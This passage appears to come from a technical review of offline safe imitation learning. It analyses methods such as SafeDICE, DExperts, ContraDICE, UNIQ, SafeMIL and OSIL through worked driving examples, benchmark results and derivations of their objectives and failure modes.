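SafeDICE's advantage over the other methods grew as the number of labelled demonstrations fell from 50 to 5. DWBC was not sensitive to the number of labels, but it remained less safe than SafeDICE. SafeDICE also outperformed the baselines on all four mixtures of preferred and non-preferred demonstrations tested, with unsafe shares from 20 to 80 per cent. A method with a fixed η would need a different setting for each archive.

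The earlier gridworld test with mismatched unsafe data is harder to interpret, because SafeDICE did better than its formula implies and avoided both bad routes completely. Suppose half the archive is unsafe, and the labelled demonstrations take route 1 in 60 per cent of cases and route 2 in 40, while the unsafe ones hidden in the archive do the reverse. The ratio dU/dN is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 on route 1 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 on route 2, so α̂ is the smaller value, 0.33. Subtraction then removes route 1 entirely but leaves route 2 with a share of (0.3 − 0.33 × 0.4)/0.67, or 25 per cent. Success in one gridworld is therefore weak evidence that SafeDICE can handle unsafe behaviour that its labels under-represent.

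### Intermediate costs and poor archives

Burnwal and colleagues criticise SafeDICE for sorting trajectories into only two groups, low-cost and high-cost. In their experiments, SafeDICE performed much like plain cloning on most tasks, and they suggest this two-group assumption as the reason.

How much the assumption matters depends on what the intermediate drivers do. Suppose the archive is 40 per cent preferred, 20 per cent non-preferred and 40 per cent intermediate, and that intermediate drivers cross red lights in 30 per cent of their steps. Red-light crossings then make up 24.8 per cent of the archive, so α̂ is 0.248/0.60 = 0.41. The subtraction removes all of these crossings, regardless of which drivers made them.

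Now suppose that the intermediate drivers never cross on red but speed in 30 per cent of their steps, while the labelled drivers never speed. Speeding makes up 12 per cent of the archive. With α̂ = 0.21, the subtraction removes none of it, and rescaling raises its share to 15 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest when intermediate trajectories are unsafe in ways that don't appear in the labelled data.

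The poor results could have other causes. Burnwal and colleagues used a gradient penalty of 10, a hundred times the value in Jang and colleagues' experiments, as well as a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Their labelled non-preferred trajectories also came from the unlabelled set, where they made up 50 of the 673 trajectories on one navigation task. A discriminator that memorised them would give their steps a score of 0.93, which sets α̂ to 50/673 = 0.07. In the driving example, that value would leave 22 per cent red-light crossings, close to the rate for plain cloning. The strong gradient penalty makes memorising less likely, but the experiment can't separate these explanations from the one about intermediate costs.

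A different criticism concerns return. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) point out in *UNIQ* that the distribution left after SafeDICE's subtraction may not be worth imitating. Hoang and colleagues repeat the point in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* and add that the method may perform worse when the unlabelled data is poor.

The criticism follows from the formula because no term in it measures progress at the task. If 30 per cent of the archive came from cars circling a car park, and the labelled drivers never did this, a subtraction with α̂ = 0.4 would raise its share to 50 per cent. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the unlabelled trajectories earn a high return. Jang and colleagues define preferred behaviour only by whether it satisfies the constraints. In their data for Button, a task in which a robot presses a series of buttons, the preferred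 demonstrations have an average return of 8.29, compared with 21.93 for the non-preferred ones. An archive of ordinary driving might roughly satisfy the high-return assumption, since most people reach their destination, but one that included learners or broken sensors would need filtering first.

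## Can a policy be pushed away from unsafe behaviour directly?

SafeDICE moves a policy towards an estimate of the preferred drivers' behaviour. Other methods add a term that explicitly rewards the policy for differing from the non-preferred drivers. On its own, this term rewards leaving the road, because hardly any driver in the data does that. Each of these methods therefore also needs a way to keep the policy close to behaviour seen in the data.

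### DExperts and its training-time version

One such method comes from text generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it from a list of probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, left the main model P unchanged and trained two helpers: an expert P⁺ on harmless comments and an anti-expert P⁻ on toxic ones. At each step, the next token x has probability proportional to

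P(x) × ( P⁺(x) / P⁻(x) )^β

where β sets the strength of the push. With β = 2, a token that the anti-expert considers four times as likely as the expert does loses a factor of 16 before rescaling.

The test of DExperts used GPT-2, with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations per prompt. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52 per cent of prompts with plain GPT-2 and 13 per cent with DExperts.

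They also tried a version without an expert, which is closer to offline safe imitation. It uses the main model in the expert's place, so the rule becomes P × (P/P⁻)^β. The toxic share was 19 per cent, still far below plain GPT-2's, but the text was less fluent and more repetitive. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, was 52, compared with 32 for full DExperts and 25 for plain GPT-2.

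The ratio P/P⁻ has no upper limit, so it could boost a token enormously if the anti-expert almost never uses it. Liu and colleagues prevent this by first keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the main model's probability. This works when good behaviour is common, but if 95 per cent of the archive's drivers crossed at a red light, the filter would remove stopping as an option.

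Jang and colleagues adapted DExperts as a baseline for SafeDICE. Robot actions are continuous, so there is no list of probabilities to adjust at each step. They therefore moved the push into training and minimised

−E over dU [ log π(a | s) ] + β E over dN [ log π(a | s) ]

The first term clones the archive, and the second lowers the probability of the labelled unsafe actions. For a single state-action pair, they combine into −(dU − β dN) log π. For small β, this is cloning with the bad drivers subtracted, as in DWBC, and the right β is again the unsafe share, 0.4. If β is above 0.42, red-light crossings have a negative weight and the loss again has no minimum.

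Continuous actions make this worse because the policy can keep moving away. Take the earlier drivers whose speeds average 50 km/h if preferred and 70 if non-preferred, which gives the archive an average of 58. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, the loss is lowest at an average speed of

(58 − 70β) / (1 − β)

This is 50 km/h at β = 0.4, which is correct, but it falls to 40 km/h at β = 0.6 and 10 km/h at β = 0.8. At β = 0.9, the car reverses at 50 km/h. If training also adjusts the width of the curve, the loss has no minimum once β passes about 0.5.

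Jang and colleagues tried eight values of β, up to 0.8, and reported the best. Even so, the average cost was within 2 of plain cloning's on four of five tasks, and higher on the fifth, Walker (173 compared with 152). The method also degenerated easily with few labelled demonstrations.

### How strong must the hold on the archive be?

The idea of maximising distance from a bad demonstrator is older than SafeDICE. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent to keep the states it visited unlike a bad demonstrator's. That agent also collected rewards, which gave it a task to do. In offline safe imitation there are no recorded rewards, so the archive has to supply the task. The objective is then to choose the distribution d that maximises

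KL(d‖dN) − ω KL(d‖dU)

where ω is the weight on staying close to the archive. Jang and colleagues reject this objective as very unstable, but whether it is depends on ω, as we can see by writing it in another way:

E over d [ log( dU / dN ) ] − (ω − 1) KL(d‖dU)

The first part rewards steps that are more common in the archive than among the non-preferred drivers. The second part penalises departures from the archive, but only if ω is above 1. At ω = 1 the penalty vanishes, and the best policy spends all its time on the step with the highest ratio. Below 1, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the objective again favours actions that nobody in the data takes.

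For ω above 1, ignoring the Bellman flow constraint, we can find the best d by setting the slope for each kind of step equal to a common constant:

log( dU / dN ) − (ω − 1)( log( d / dU ) + 1 ) = constant

Solving for d gives

d ∝ ( dU^ω / dN )^(1/(ω−1)) = dU × ( dU / dN )^(1/(ω−1))

This is the DExperts rule without an expert, with β = 1/(ω − 1), applied to shares of time instead of tokens. The β = 2 used for GPT-2 corresponds to ω = 1.5. The driving example gives these results:

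| ω | A: clear lane | B: shared road | C: red light crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | almost 100% | 0.02% | almost 0% |
| 1.5 | 96.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.75 | 90.9% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| Preferred drivers | 70% | 28% | 2% |

No value of ω makes the car drive like the preferred drivers. At ω = 1.75 it crosses red lights as rarely as they do, but spends only a quarter as much time on shared roads. At ω = 10 it keeps its time on shared roads, but also keeps most of the archive's red-light crossings.

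SafeDICE avoids this trade-off because it uses a different reward. Both objectives are a reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the archive, and at ω = 2 the penalties are identical. SafeDICE mainly punishes crossing a red light, with rewards of 0.42 for a clear lane, −0.03 for a shared road and −2.53 for a crossing. The corresponding push-away rewards are 1.53, −0.04 and −0.87, so that objective mainly rewards whatever the bad drivers do least.

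The difference is larger for rare behaviour. Suppose drivers wait in a lay-by for one in 1,000 steps in the archive, but the labelled drivers do so for only one in 100,000. SafeDICE can multiply a step's share by at most 1/(1 − α), so waiting rises to about 0.17 per cent. The push-away objective multiplies it by 100 at ω = 2 and by 10,000 at ω = 1.5, before rescaling. After rescaling, the car would wait about 4 per cent of the time at ω = 2 and half the time at ω = 1.5. If the labelled drivers never waited, the ratio of the archive share to the labelled share would be infinite, and no value of ω would help. In practice, a discriminator with limited outputs keeps the ratio finite, but the size of the effect then depends on how the discriminator was trained.

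A designer also has to choose ω. SafeDICE has a rule for setting α from the data, but ω cannot be set this way, because every value above 1 gives a valid answer to a slightly different problem.

### ContraDICE: hold on to good examples instead

The objective is easier to use if the policy stays close to known good behaviour instead of a mixed archive. ContraDICE, which Hoang and colleagues introduce in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, assumes a few expert demonstrations, a few undesirable ones and a large unlabelled set. Writing dG and dB for the good and bad distributions, it minimises

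KL(d‖dG) − κ KL(d‖dB)

where κ is the weight on the push. Apart from scale, this is the objective above with dG in place of dU and κ = 1/ω.

Each KL divergence contains a term d log d, which is convex. In the difference, these terms combine into (1 − κ) d log d and everything else is linear in d, so the objective is convex when κ is at most 1. This cancellation is special to the KL divergence. Hoang and colleagues show that with other common divergences, the objective can lose convexity even when κ is small.

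The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train one discriminator to tell the good examples from the combined good and unlabelled data, and another to do the same for the bad examples. Their outputs give the ratios dG/dU and dB/dU, where dU now describes the combined data.
2. Score every recorded step with Ψ = log(dG/dU) − κ log(dB/dU), which is high for steps typical of the expert and low for steps typical of the bad demonstrations.
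3. Learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in state s.
4. Clone the combined data, giving each step a weight that grows exponentially with Q.

Step 3 uses the same duality as SafeDICE to enforce the Bellman flow constraint, which produces a similar exponential. Hoang and colleagues found this exponential unstable and replaced it with a linear lower bound, eˣ ≥ 1 + x. When they kept the exponential and clipped its input, training no longer crashed, but scores fell and the method failed to learn some tasks.

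The replacement is convex in Q, but convexity doesn't guarantee a minimum. Adding a constant K to every Q-value changes the loss by

(1 − γ) K ( 1 − E over dU [ exp( Ψ / (1 − κ) ) ] )

With the preferred drivers as dG, the non-preferred drivers as dB and κ = 0.6, the expectation is about 13. Raising every Q-value therefore lowers the loss forever, so the push-away term makes the loss unbounded again. For stability, Hoang and colleagues also penalise the square of the reward implied by Q, which prevents this in practice.

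The experiments cover 18 datasets from simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen task. Each has one expert demonstration, 10 or 25 bad ones, and an unlabelled set. The unlabelled set contains the whole dataset that the bad demonstrations came from, plus 1 to 100 expert demonstrations. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the benchmark's expert level.

| Method | Labelled examples it uses | Average score |
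|---|---|---|
| DWBC, adapted | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| Plain cloning of the unlabelled set | None | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier imitation method | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without the push | Good | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

The comparison with SafeDICE is uneven because SafeDICE was not given the expert demonstration. Comparing the two versions of ContraDICE is fairer, and adding the push away from unsafe behaviour raised the average score on all 18 datasets. The largest gain was from 34.5 to 92.1, on a task in which the robot hand moves a ball.

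This is good evidence that bad examples help when good ones are scarce. With three to five expert demonstrations, the version without the push also came close to its best performance. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad demonstrations help about as much as one good one.

If the learner knew dG exactly, the push could only make the policy worse. The best policy with κ = 0 would be the expert's own, whereas with κ = 0.6 the car in the driving example would spend 98 per cent of its time in clear lanes and 2 per cent on shared roads. The push probably helps because one demonstration gives a poor estimate of dG, and the bad examples show which features matter.

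The experiments don't test safety. The bad demonstrations came from datasets that score below the expert's, so avoiding them also raised the return, and nobody measured a cost. A cost limit matters most in the opposite case, where unsafe behaviour earns more. Hoang and colleagues also set κ separately for each task, at values from 0.2 to 0.8. Without a simulator, a designer would have no obvious way to choose it. (The abstract of *DualCOIL*, from ICML 2026, describes the same objective and convexity result in nearly the same words, so it is probably the published version of ContraDICE.)

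### UNIQ: learn a reward that the bad drivers fail to earn

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, return to the setting without good examples. Their method, which first circulated as UNIQ, looks for a reward function r and a policy π together. It minimises

E over dN [ r ] − E over dπ [ r ] − H(π) + ψ(r)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and ψ is a penalty that keeps rewards from growing without limit. The best reward is low on the bad demonstrations and high on whatever the policy does.

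Ordinary imitation trains the reward to expose differences between the policy and the expert, and trains the policy to remove them. UNIQ trains both to increase the policy's difference from the bad drivers. For a fixed policy, choosing the best reward turns the first, second and fourth terms into a distance between dπ and dN, so UNIQ also maximises a distance.

Searching over rewards and policies separately would be slow, so UNIQ uses inverse Q-learning, a technique from ordinary imitation that learns only Q. Any Q implies both a policy, which chooses action a with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and a reward:

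r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ],  where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

In ordinary imitation, this gives a problem with no bad local optima. Hoang and colleagues show that reversing the goal removes this property, so UNIQ's training could settle on a poor solution.

Training first estimates the ratio dN/dU with a pair of discriminators. It then reweights the archive steps with this ratio, so that the average over the bad drivers can use the whole archive instead of a few labelled recordings. Finally, it clones the archive, weighting each step by exp(Q − V).

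Hoang and colleagues argue that the reweighting makes the result independent of the archive's quality, in theory. This is true of the average over dN, but the archive also enters through the penalty and the cloning. Suppose ψ is half the squared reward, averaged over the archive, a simplified version of the penalty they use. The best reward is then (dπ − dN)/dU, and the distance is

½ Σ ( dπ − dN )² / dU

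Always driving in a clear lane scores 1.8, and the preferred drivers' mixture scores 1.1. Always leaving the road scores about 500,000 if one in a million steps in the archive leaves the road. The penalty makes the distance finite, but leaving the road still scores far higher under the objective. The final cloning step protects the policy, because cloning can only strengthen actions that the archive contains. UNIQ therefore depends on the archive for its safety, even though only the bad drivers appear in its objective.

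The preprint reports tests on four Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated point robot or car has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each archive had 1,600 demonstrations from a controller trained without a cost limit, plus 1,600, 400 or 100 from one trained with a limit. These are the average costs and returns with 1,600 of each:

| Task | Cost limit | Constrained controller: cost, return | SafeDICE: cost, return | UNIQ: cost, return |
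|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 25 | 22.3, 25.3 | 36.3, 26.6 | 23.5, 20.7 |
| Car, goals | 25 | 21.0, 25.7 | 36.4, 29.8 | 15.4, 21.0 |
| Point, buttons | 25 | 24.4, 15.6 | 66.5, 23.0 | 12.2, 8.8 |
| Car, buttons | 50 | 51.6, 4.1 | 116.2, 11.8 | 35.9, 2.3 |

UNIQ kept its average cost within the limit on all four of these tasks. Across all 12 combinations of task and archive, it always had the lowest average cost and met the limit in five. The five other methods, which included plain cloning, DWBC and SafeDICE, never met the limit. With only 100 constrained demonstrations, UNIQ exceeded the limit on every task.

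UNIQ also lost return unnecessarily. On the first three tasks, the constrained controller met the limit with a higher return, so an accurate copy of it would have been a better policy. UNIQ got about 80 per cent of that controller's return on the goal tasks and 56 per cent on the button tasks. Hoang and colleagues attribute the low returns on the button tasks to UNIQ avoiding the undesired actions, which leaves it no high-return options. The driving example shows how this can happen, because a strong push makes the car avoid shared roads as well as red-light crossings.

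The fourth task shows an advantage of pushing a policy away from unsafe behaviour. The constrained controller slightly exceeded the limit, so a perfect copy would have exceeded it too. UNIQ's cost fell below the controller's, to 35.9, which was within the limit. SafeDICE tries to match the preferred distribution, so it has little scope to improve on demonstrators who barely comply. In a separate test, UNIQ also had a lower cost than a policy cloned from the constrained demonstrations alone. For a designer who puts the limit first, reducing cost further than the demonstrators did is an acceptable error as long as the policy still does its job.

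UNIQ's results are less encouraging in its worst episodes. On the first task in the table, its average cost was just within the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 101. DWBC's worst tenth averaged 90, although its average cost over all episodes was higher than UNIQ's.

### The same loss in language models

A developer with a collection of toxic replies could fine-tune a chatbot to make them less likely by minimising log π(reply | prompt). This is the second term of the training-time DExperts loss, and it is unbounded for the same reason. Cutting a reply's probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowers the loss by 4.6, and so does the next hundredfold cut, even though the reply is already very rare. Because all replies depend on the same network weights, continuing to lower the probability of toxic replies can also damage ordinary ones.

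Negative preference optimisation, a method for making language models forget unwanted text, replaces this loss with

(2/τ) log( 1 + ( π / π₀ )^τ )

where π₀ is the original model's probability for the reply and τ is a setting chosen in advance. The loss can't fall below zero. With τ = 1, the first hundredfold cut lowers it by 1.37 and the second by only 0.02, so training soon stops pushing. With τ = 0.1 the two cuts are worth 4.1 and 3.1, which is much closer to the unbounded loss. The bound limits how hard training pushes, but it doesn't determine what the model writes instead. A developer still needs a second term that keeps ordinary replies close to the original model's, much as ω keeps the car close to the archive.

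## Can the missing cost be learned from whole trajectories?

Each method described so far chooses which recorded behaviour to copy or avoid without estimating the cost of any step. SafeMIL and OSIL, which Burnwal and colleagues presented at two conferences in 2026, both train a network ĉ(s, a) to estimate every step's cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, using only labels on whole trajectories. A good estimate would be very useful, because a learner that knew the true costs could compare its policy's cost with the limit.

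### Bags of trajectories

SafeMIL uses multiple instance learning, which trains a classifier from labels on groups of examples, called bags. A bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive. For instance, a clinic might know that at least one of a patient's scans shows a tumour, but not which.

The obvious approach, treating each trajectory as a bag and its steps as the examples, doesn't suit a cost limit. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does something similar for chains of reasoning, where the label on a chain is the maximum of the labels on its successive prefixes. But a trajectory with a cost of 20 is within a limit of 25 even though it contains unsafe steps. The learner would also need some trajectories known to contain no unsafe steps, and nobody has labelled any.

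Burnwal and colleagues avoid both problems by using trajectories as the examples. A bag is K trajectories drawn at random, with replacement. A bag from the labelled set is negative because everything in it is non-preferred. A bag from the archive is positive if it contains at least one preferred trajectory ("positive" means good here), which happens with probability

1 − α^K

where α is the unsafe share.

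| Bag size K | 5% of archive preferred | 60% of archive preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The main experiments use bags of 128. Even if only one in twenty archive trajectories is preferred, nearly every archive bag of that size contains at least one preferred trajectory.

### The score and its assumption

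Each bag gets a score, which is the average learned cost of its trajectories:

Score(B) = (1/K) Σ over τ in B [ Σₜ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Training draws one bag from each set and uses the Bradley–Terry loss from preference learning to adjust ĉ so that the labelled bag gets the higher score. The network receives no labels showing which trajectories in the archive bag were preferred.

Burnwal and colleagues prove that the labelled bag has the higher score with probability 1 − α^K, assuming that non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. If those costs are exactly equal and preferred trajectories cost less, the labelled bag scores higher whenever the archive bag contains at least one preferred trajectory, and the two bags tie otherwise.

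The costs in the experiments are probably not that similar. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, trained their data-collecting policies under different cost limits and thinned out trajectories with nearly the same cost and return to keep the data diverse. For Walker, the non-preferred trajectories have an average cost of 324.70 in SafeMIL and 615.98 in OSIL, although both sets come from the high-cost, high-return part of the same benchmark.

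This could matter for the simulated swimming robot, whose average costs in SafeMIL are 166.64 for non-preferred trajectories and 9.94 for preferred ones. If non-preferred costs have a standard deviation of 50, only 5 per cent of the archive is preferred, and the learned cost equals the true one, then the archive's average cost is only 7.8 below the labelled set's. A labelled bag of 128 would score higher than an archive bag of the same size in about 87 per cent of draws, compared with 99.9 per cent in the theorem.

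However, the method mainly needs labelled trajectories to have a higher average cost than archive trajectories, so similar costs aren't really necessary. Larger bags make the comparison more reliable if this condition holds, but more consistently wrong if the labelled trajectories have a lower average cost. For example, suppose that people mostly report mild violations, with a cost of 100, while half the archive trajectories have a cost of 10 and the other half 250. The archive's average is 130, so training wrongly treats the labelled trajectories as having the higher average cost. The SafeMIL experiments avoid this because the labelled trajectories have costs in the top quarter.

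Large bags have another drawback. As K grows, both scores settle at their averages, and the loss depends only on the difference between them, which is proportional to

Σ ( dN(s, a) − dU(s, a) ) ĉ(s, a)

The best ĉ is then 1 for every kind of step that is slightly more common in the labelled set than in the archive, or much more common, and 0 for everything else. In the driving example, red-light crossings get a cost of 1 and clear lanes get 0. But shared roads also get 1, because they make up 30 per cent of the labelled steps and 28.8 per cent of the archive. If training compared single steps instead, the best cost for shared roads would be about 0.66. A real network gives less extreme values because it is smooth and training stops early, but training still pushes the costs towards 0 or 1.

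### What bag size and length change

Burnwal and colleagues tested bags of 1, 8, 16, 64 and 128 on two tasks. With the swimming robot, cost fell as the bags grew and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. On Point-Goal1, where a robot moves between goals and avoids hazards, larger bags improved safety only marginally, and bags of 1 and 8 also did marginally better. The theorem doesn't explain why small bags would do well. The loss of gradation described above might explain this, but the experiments did not test that possibility.

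SafeMIL trains on short pieces of trajectories because whole ones take a lot of computation to process. Suppose unsafe steps are scattered at random and make up 20 of every 1,000 steps in the labelled trajectories and 8 of every 1,000 in the archive. A bag of 128 five-step pieces then contains an average of about 13 unsafe steps if it comes from the labelled set and 5 if it comes from the archive. The labelled bag contains more unsafe steps than the archive bag about 96 per cent of the time.

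The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. With bags of 128, pieces of 1, 5 and 10 steps produced similarly safe policies on the swimming task, and longer pieces produced slightly safer ones on Point-Goal1.

### From a learned cost to a policy

Once ĉ is trained, SafeMIL clones the archive and gives each trajectory the weight

w(τ) = exp( −Ĉ(τ) / 0.5 ),  where Ĉ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)

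The 0.5 is set in advance, and it makes the weights fall sharply as the learned cost rises. With γ = 0.99, the learned total Ĉ for a long trajectory can range from 0 to 100. If the formula is applied to whole trajectories, a trajectory with a total of 20 gets a weight nearly 500 million times smaller than one with a total of 10. The policy would then copy only the few archive trajectories with the lowest learned cost.

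Weighting whole trajectories helps with credit assignment. In the earlier example of the bend, it lowers the weight of the fast entry along with that of the steps off the road, without a Bellman flow constraint. But it also discards the good driving in a bad trajectory, and a trajectory that enters the bend too fast but stays on the road by luck keeps a high weight.

Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step separately by 1 − ĉ(s, a). Safety and return were similar on the swimming task and Point-Goal1, but that may be due more to the tasks than to the weights. For example, the swimming robot incurs a cost whenever it moves too fast, so the unsafe step is often the one where it made the mistake.

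### OSIL adds a cost critic

OSIL also learns a cost from comparisons, but it compares single pieces of trajectories instead of bags. Burnwal and colleagues split the cost model into an encoder, which turns each state-action pair into a unit vector z, and a linear layer, which turns z into a cost between 0 and 1.

Two losses train the model together. The preference loss is the same Bradley–Terry loss, applied to one labelled piece and one archive piece. The contrastive loss gives nearby steps similar vectors. For a step t and another step t′ from the same five-step piece, it is

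−log( exp(zₜ · zₜ′ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(zₜ · zₖ / 0.1) )

where k runs over the steps in the batch. The dot product is 1 when two vectors are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The loss falls when t is closer to its neighbours than to steps from other pieces. Dividing by 0.1 makes this a sharp test, since a similarity of 0.9 counts about 3,000 times as much as one of 0.1.

The contrastive loss doesn't use the safety labels, but it helps by spreading the costs learned from them to nearby steps. If the model assigns a high cost to leaving the road, the steps just before it tend to get a higher cost too. This can also raise the cost of harmless nearby steps.

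OSIL then trains a cost critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the learned policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

ĉ(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next recorded state. This carries costs backwards in time. If every step off the road costs 1 and γ = 0.9, a fast entry to the bend has a long-run cost of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though the entry itself costs nothing.

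### Replacing reward with closeness to the data

OSIL needs a substitute for the missing reward. Burnwal and colleagues derive one from a lower bound on return:

return(π) ≥ return(πU) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) √KLmax

Here πU is the policy that generated the archive, KLmax is the largest value of KL(πU‖π) in any state, and ε is the largest difference that one action can make to the learned policy's expected return. If returns in the archive are high, a policy that stays close to πU must also earn a high return.

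The guarantee weakens quickly as KLmax grows. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the discounted return can't exceed 100. If ε = 1, a KLmax of 0.01 allows a loss of 20, and a KLmax of 0.25 allows a loss of 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Burnwal and colleagues treat return(πU) as the best achievable return, so maximising the bound means minimising the distance from the archive. They replace the largest KL divergence with the average over recorded states, which gives ordinary behaviour cloning. They acknowledge that the average can hide large differences in rarely visited states.

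The difficulty is that πU includes the bad drivers. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already pointed out that a policy may be unable to stay close to mixed data and meet a cost limit at the same time. OSIL handles the conflict by adding the two aims together:

−E over dU [ log π(a | s) ] + λ E[ Q(s₀, π(s₀)) ]

Suppose half the drivers in the archive cross at a certain red light, and crossing adds Δ to the critic's estimate. The best crossing probability falls from 29 per cent when λΔ = 1 to 9 per cent when λΔ = 5 and 1 per cent when λΔ = 50. It never reaches zero, because the cloning loss becomes infinite if the policy gives a recorded action zero probability. How much unsafe behaviour remains therefore depends on λ.

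### The adaptive penalty

OSIL sets λ by comparing the policy's actions with the recorded ones:

λ = λ₀ / average of exp( Q(s₀, a₀) − Q(s₀, π(s₀)) )

If the policy's actions cost 2 more than the recorded actions everywhere, λ rises to 7.4 times λ₀, and if they cost 2 less, it falls to λ₀/7.4. Both Q values are calculated as if the learned policy takes over after the action, so they compare single actions rather than whole ways of driving.

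The user still has to choose λ₀. Burnwal and colleagues use 0.01 for tasks with a speed limit and 0.005 for navigation tasks. On Point-Circle2, where a robot circles inside a boundary, results were sensitive to λ₀, although the adaptive version could learn safer policies than the version with a fixed λ.

### Testing OSIL's parts

Removing the contrastive loss raised the average cost over the six tasks without improving return. The loss helped on every task except swimming. On Point-Circle2, pieces shorter than 30 steps, the longest length tested, tended to work better and trained faster.

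Burnwal and colleagues also tested wrong labels on Point-Circle2 by replacing some labelled trajectories with random ones from the archive. OSIL still did better than the other methods with 20 per cent wrong labels, but its results worsened as the share rose to 50 per cent. This decline is expected, because the replacements bring the average cost of the labelled set closer to that of the archive. The averages start at 248.02 for the labelled set and 130.24 for the archive, a gap of 118, which shrinks to 94 with 20 per cent of the labels replaced and to 59 with 50 per cent.

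OSIL also became less safe with fewer bad examples or a smaller archive. These tests of label noise and dataset size used only the Point-Circle2 task, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

The most informative test replaced the learned cost with the true one. This made almost no difference on the three speed-limit tasks but gave better results on Point-Circle2. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the learned cost also produced low-cost policies, but with less return than the true cost.

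The lost return could come from assigning cost to the wrong steps or from the size of the learned costs. If the network doubles the cost of every step, the critic's estimates double, and the cost term counts for more relative to cloning at the same λ. The learned and true costs are in different units, so the same λ₀ can penalize much more harshly with one than with the other.

### A learned cost has no natural unit

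Comparisons can show which of two trajectories costs more, but applying a limit requires knowing how much each one costs. The free constant in preference learning is therefore a problem for costs too. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also analyses this constant.

Suppose the true limit is 25, and two cost models differ by 0.015 at each of 1,000 steps. Without discounting, their totals differ by 15:

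| Trajectory | True cost | Learned total, model 1 | Learned total, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| X | 20 | 14 | 29 |
| Y | 30 | 17 | 32 |
| Z | 60 | 25 | 40 |

Both models rank the trajectories correctly and have the same preference loss. But a threshold of 25 accepts all four trajectories under model 1 and only W under model 2, when it should accept W and X.

The true costs don't determine the size of the differences either. In the earlier calculation for preference learning, the gap between a clear lane and a red-light crossing depended on how much of the archive was unsafe, even though crossing was always equally dangerous. Restricting ĉ to values between 0 and 1 keeps it finite but doesn't tie it to the true cost.

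Discounting adds a further mismatch, because Liu and colleagues define the benchmark's limit by the plain sum of costs over an episode, while SafeMIL and OSIL discount their totals. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start. The effect is small within a five-step piece but large over a whole trajectory.

This is why the encouraging match between OSIL's predicted and true cost totals, described earlier, does not solve the problem. A researcher who has the true costs can find the conversion by plotting the predicted totals against the true ones, but the learner has no true costs.

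### The limit is missing from the training

OSIL starts from a constrained problem: minimise the cloning loss subject to E[Q] ≤ b. For a fixed λ, leaving b out of the Lagrangian is harmless because b only adds a constant. But the usual method, which *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) builds on, also compares the estimated cost with b during training to decide whether to raise or lower λ.

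OSIL instead sets λ by comparing the policy's actions with the recorded actions. The limit b therefore appears in the constrained problem but not in the loss that OSIL minimises, the rule for λ, or the algorithm's list of inputs. Two designers with the same data would get the same policy even if one set a limit of 10 and the other a limit of 100. In effect, OSIL minimises a weighted sum whose weight adjusts automatically, so it has the problem discussed earlier that nobody can tell in advance which weight will meet the limit.

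SafeMIL has the same gap. Burnwal and colleagues describe a version that copies only trajectories whose total learned cost is below a threshold, but the version they train uses soft weights and has no threshold.

In the published abstracts, Burnwal and colleagues describe the SafeMIL policy as one that "satisfies cost constraints" and OSIL's policies in similar terms. The methods can produce low-cost policies, and these may well stay within a given limit. But the training doesn't enforce the limit, so each policy has to be tested to see whether it complies.

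Labels that refer to the limit would help. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses judgements of whether a trajectory stayed within acceptable bounds. Its model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to estimate the probability that the trajectory is acceptable. If two steps have factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and all the others have 1, the estimate is 0.4. The designer then requires, say, at least 90 per cent of trajectories to be acceptable, which means the same thing whatever the units of the hidden cost.

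TraCeS needs examples of acceptable behaviour as well as violations, and it collects new trajectories during training, so it is not a direct replacement. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) also learns a cost from judgements on whole trajectories, but Low and colleagues note that its method assumes a known threshold.

Fixed reference points can also set a scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models for language models that also estimate how much people's judgements vary. Comparisons alone do not determine the level or scale of such a model. The researchers prove that labels showing whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar are enough to determine both.

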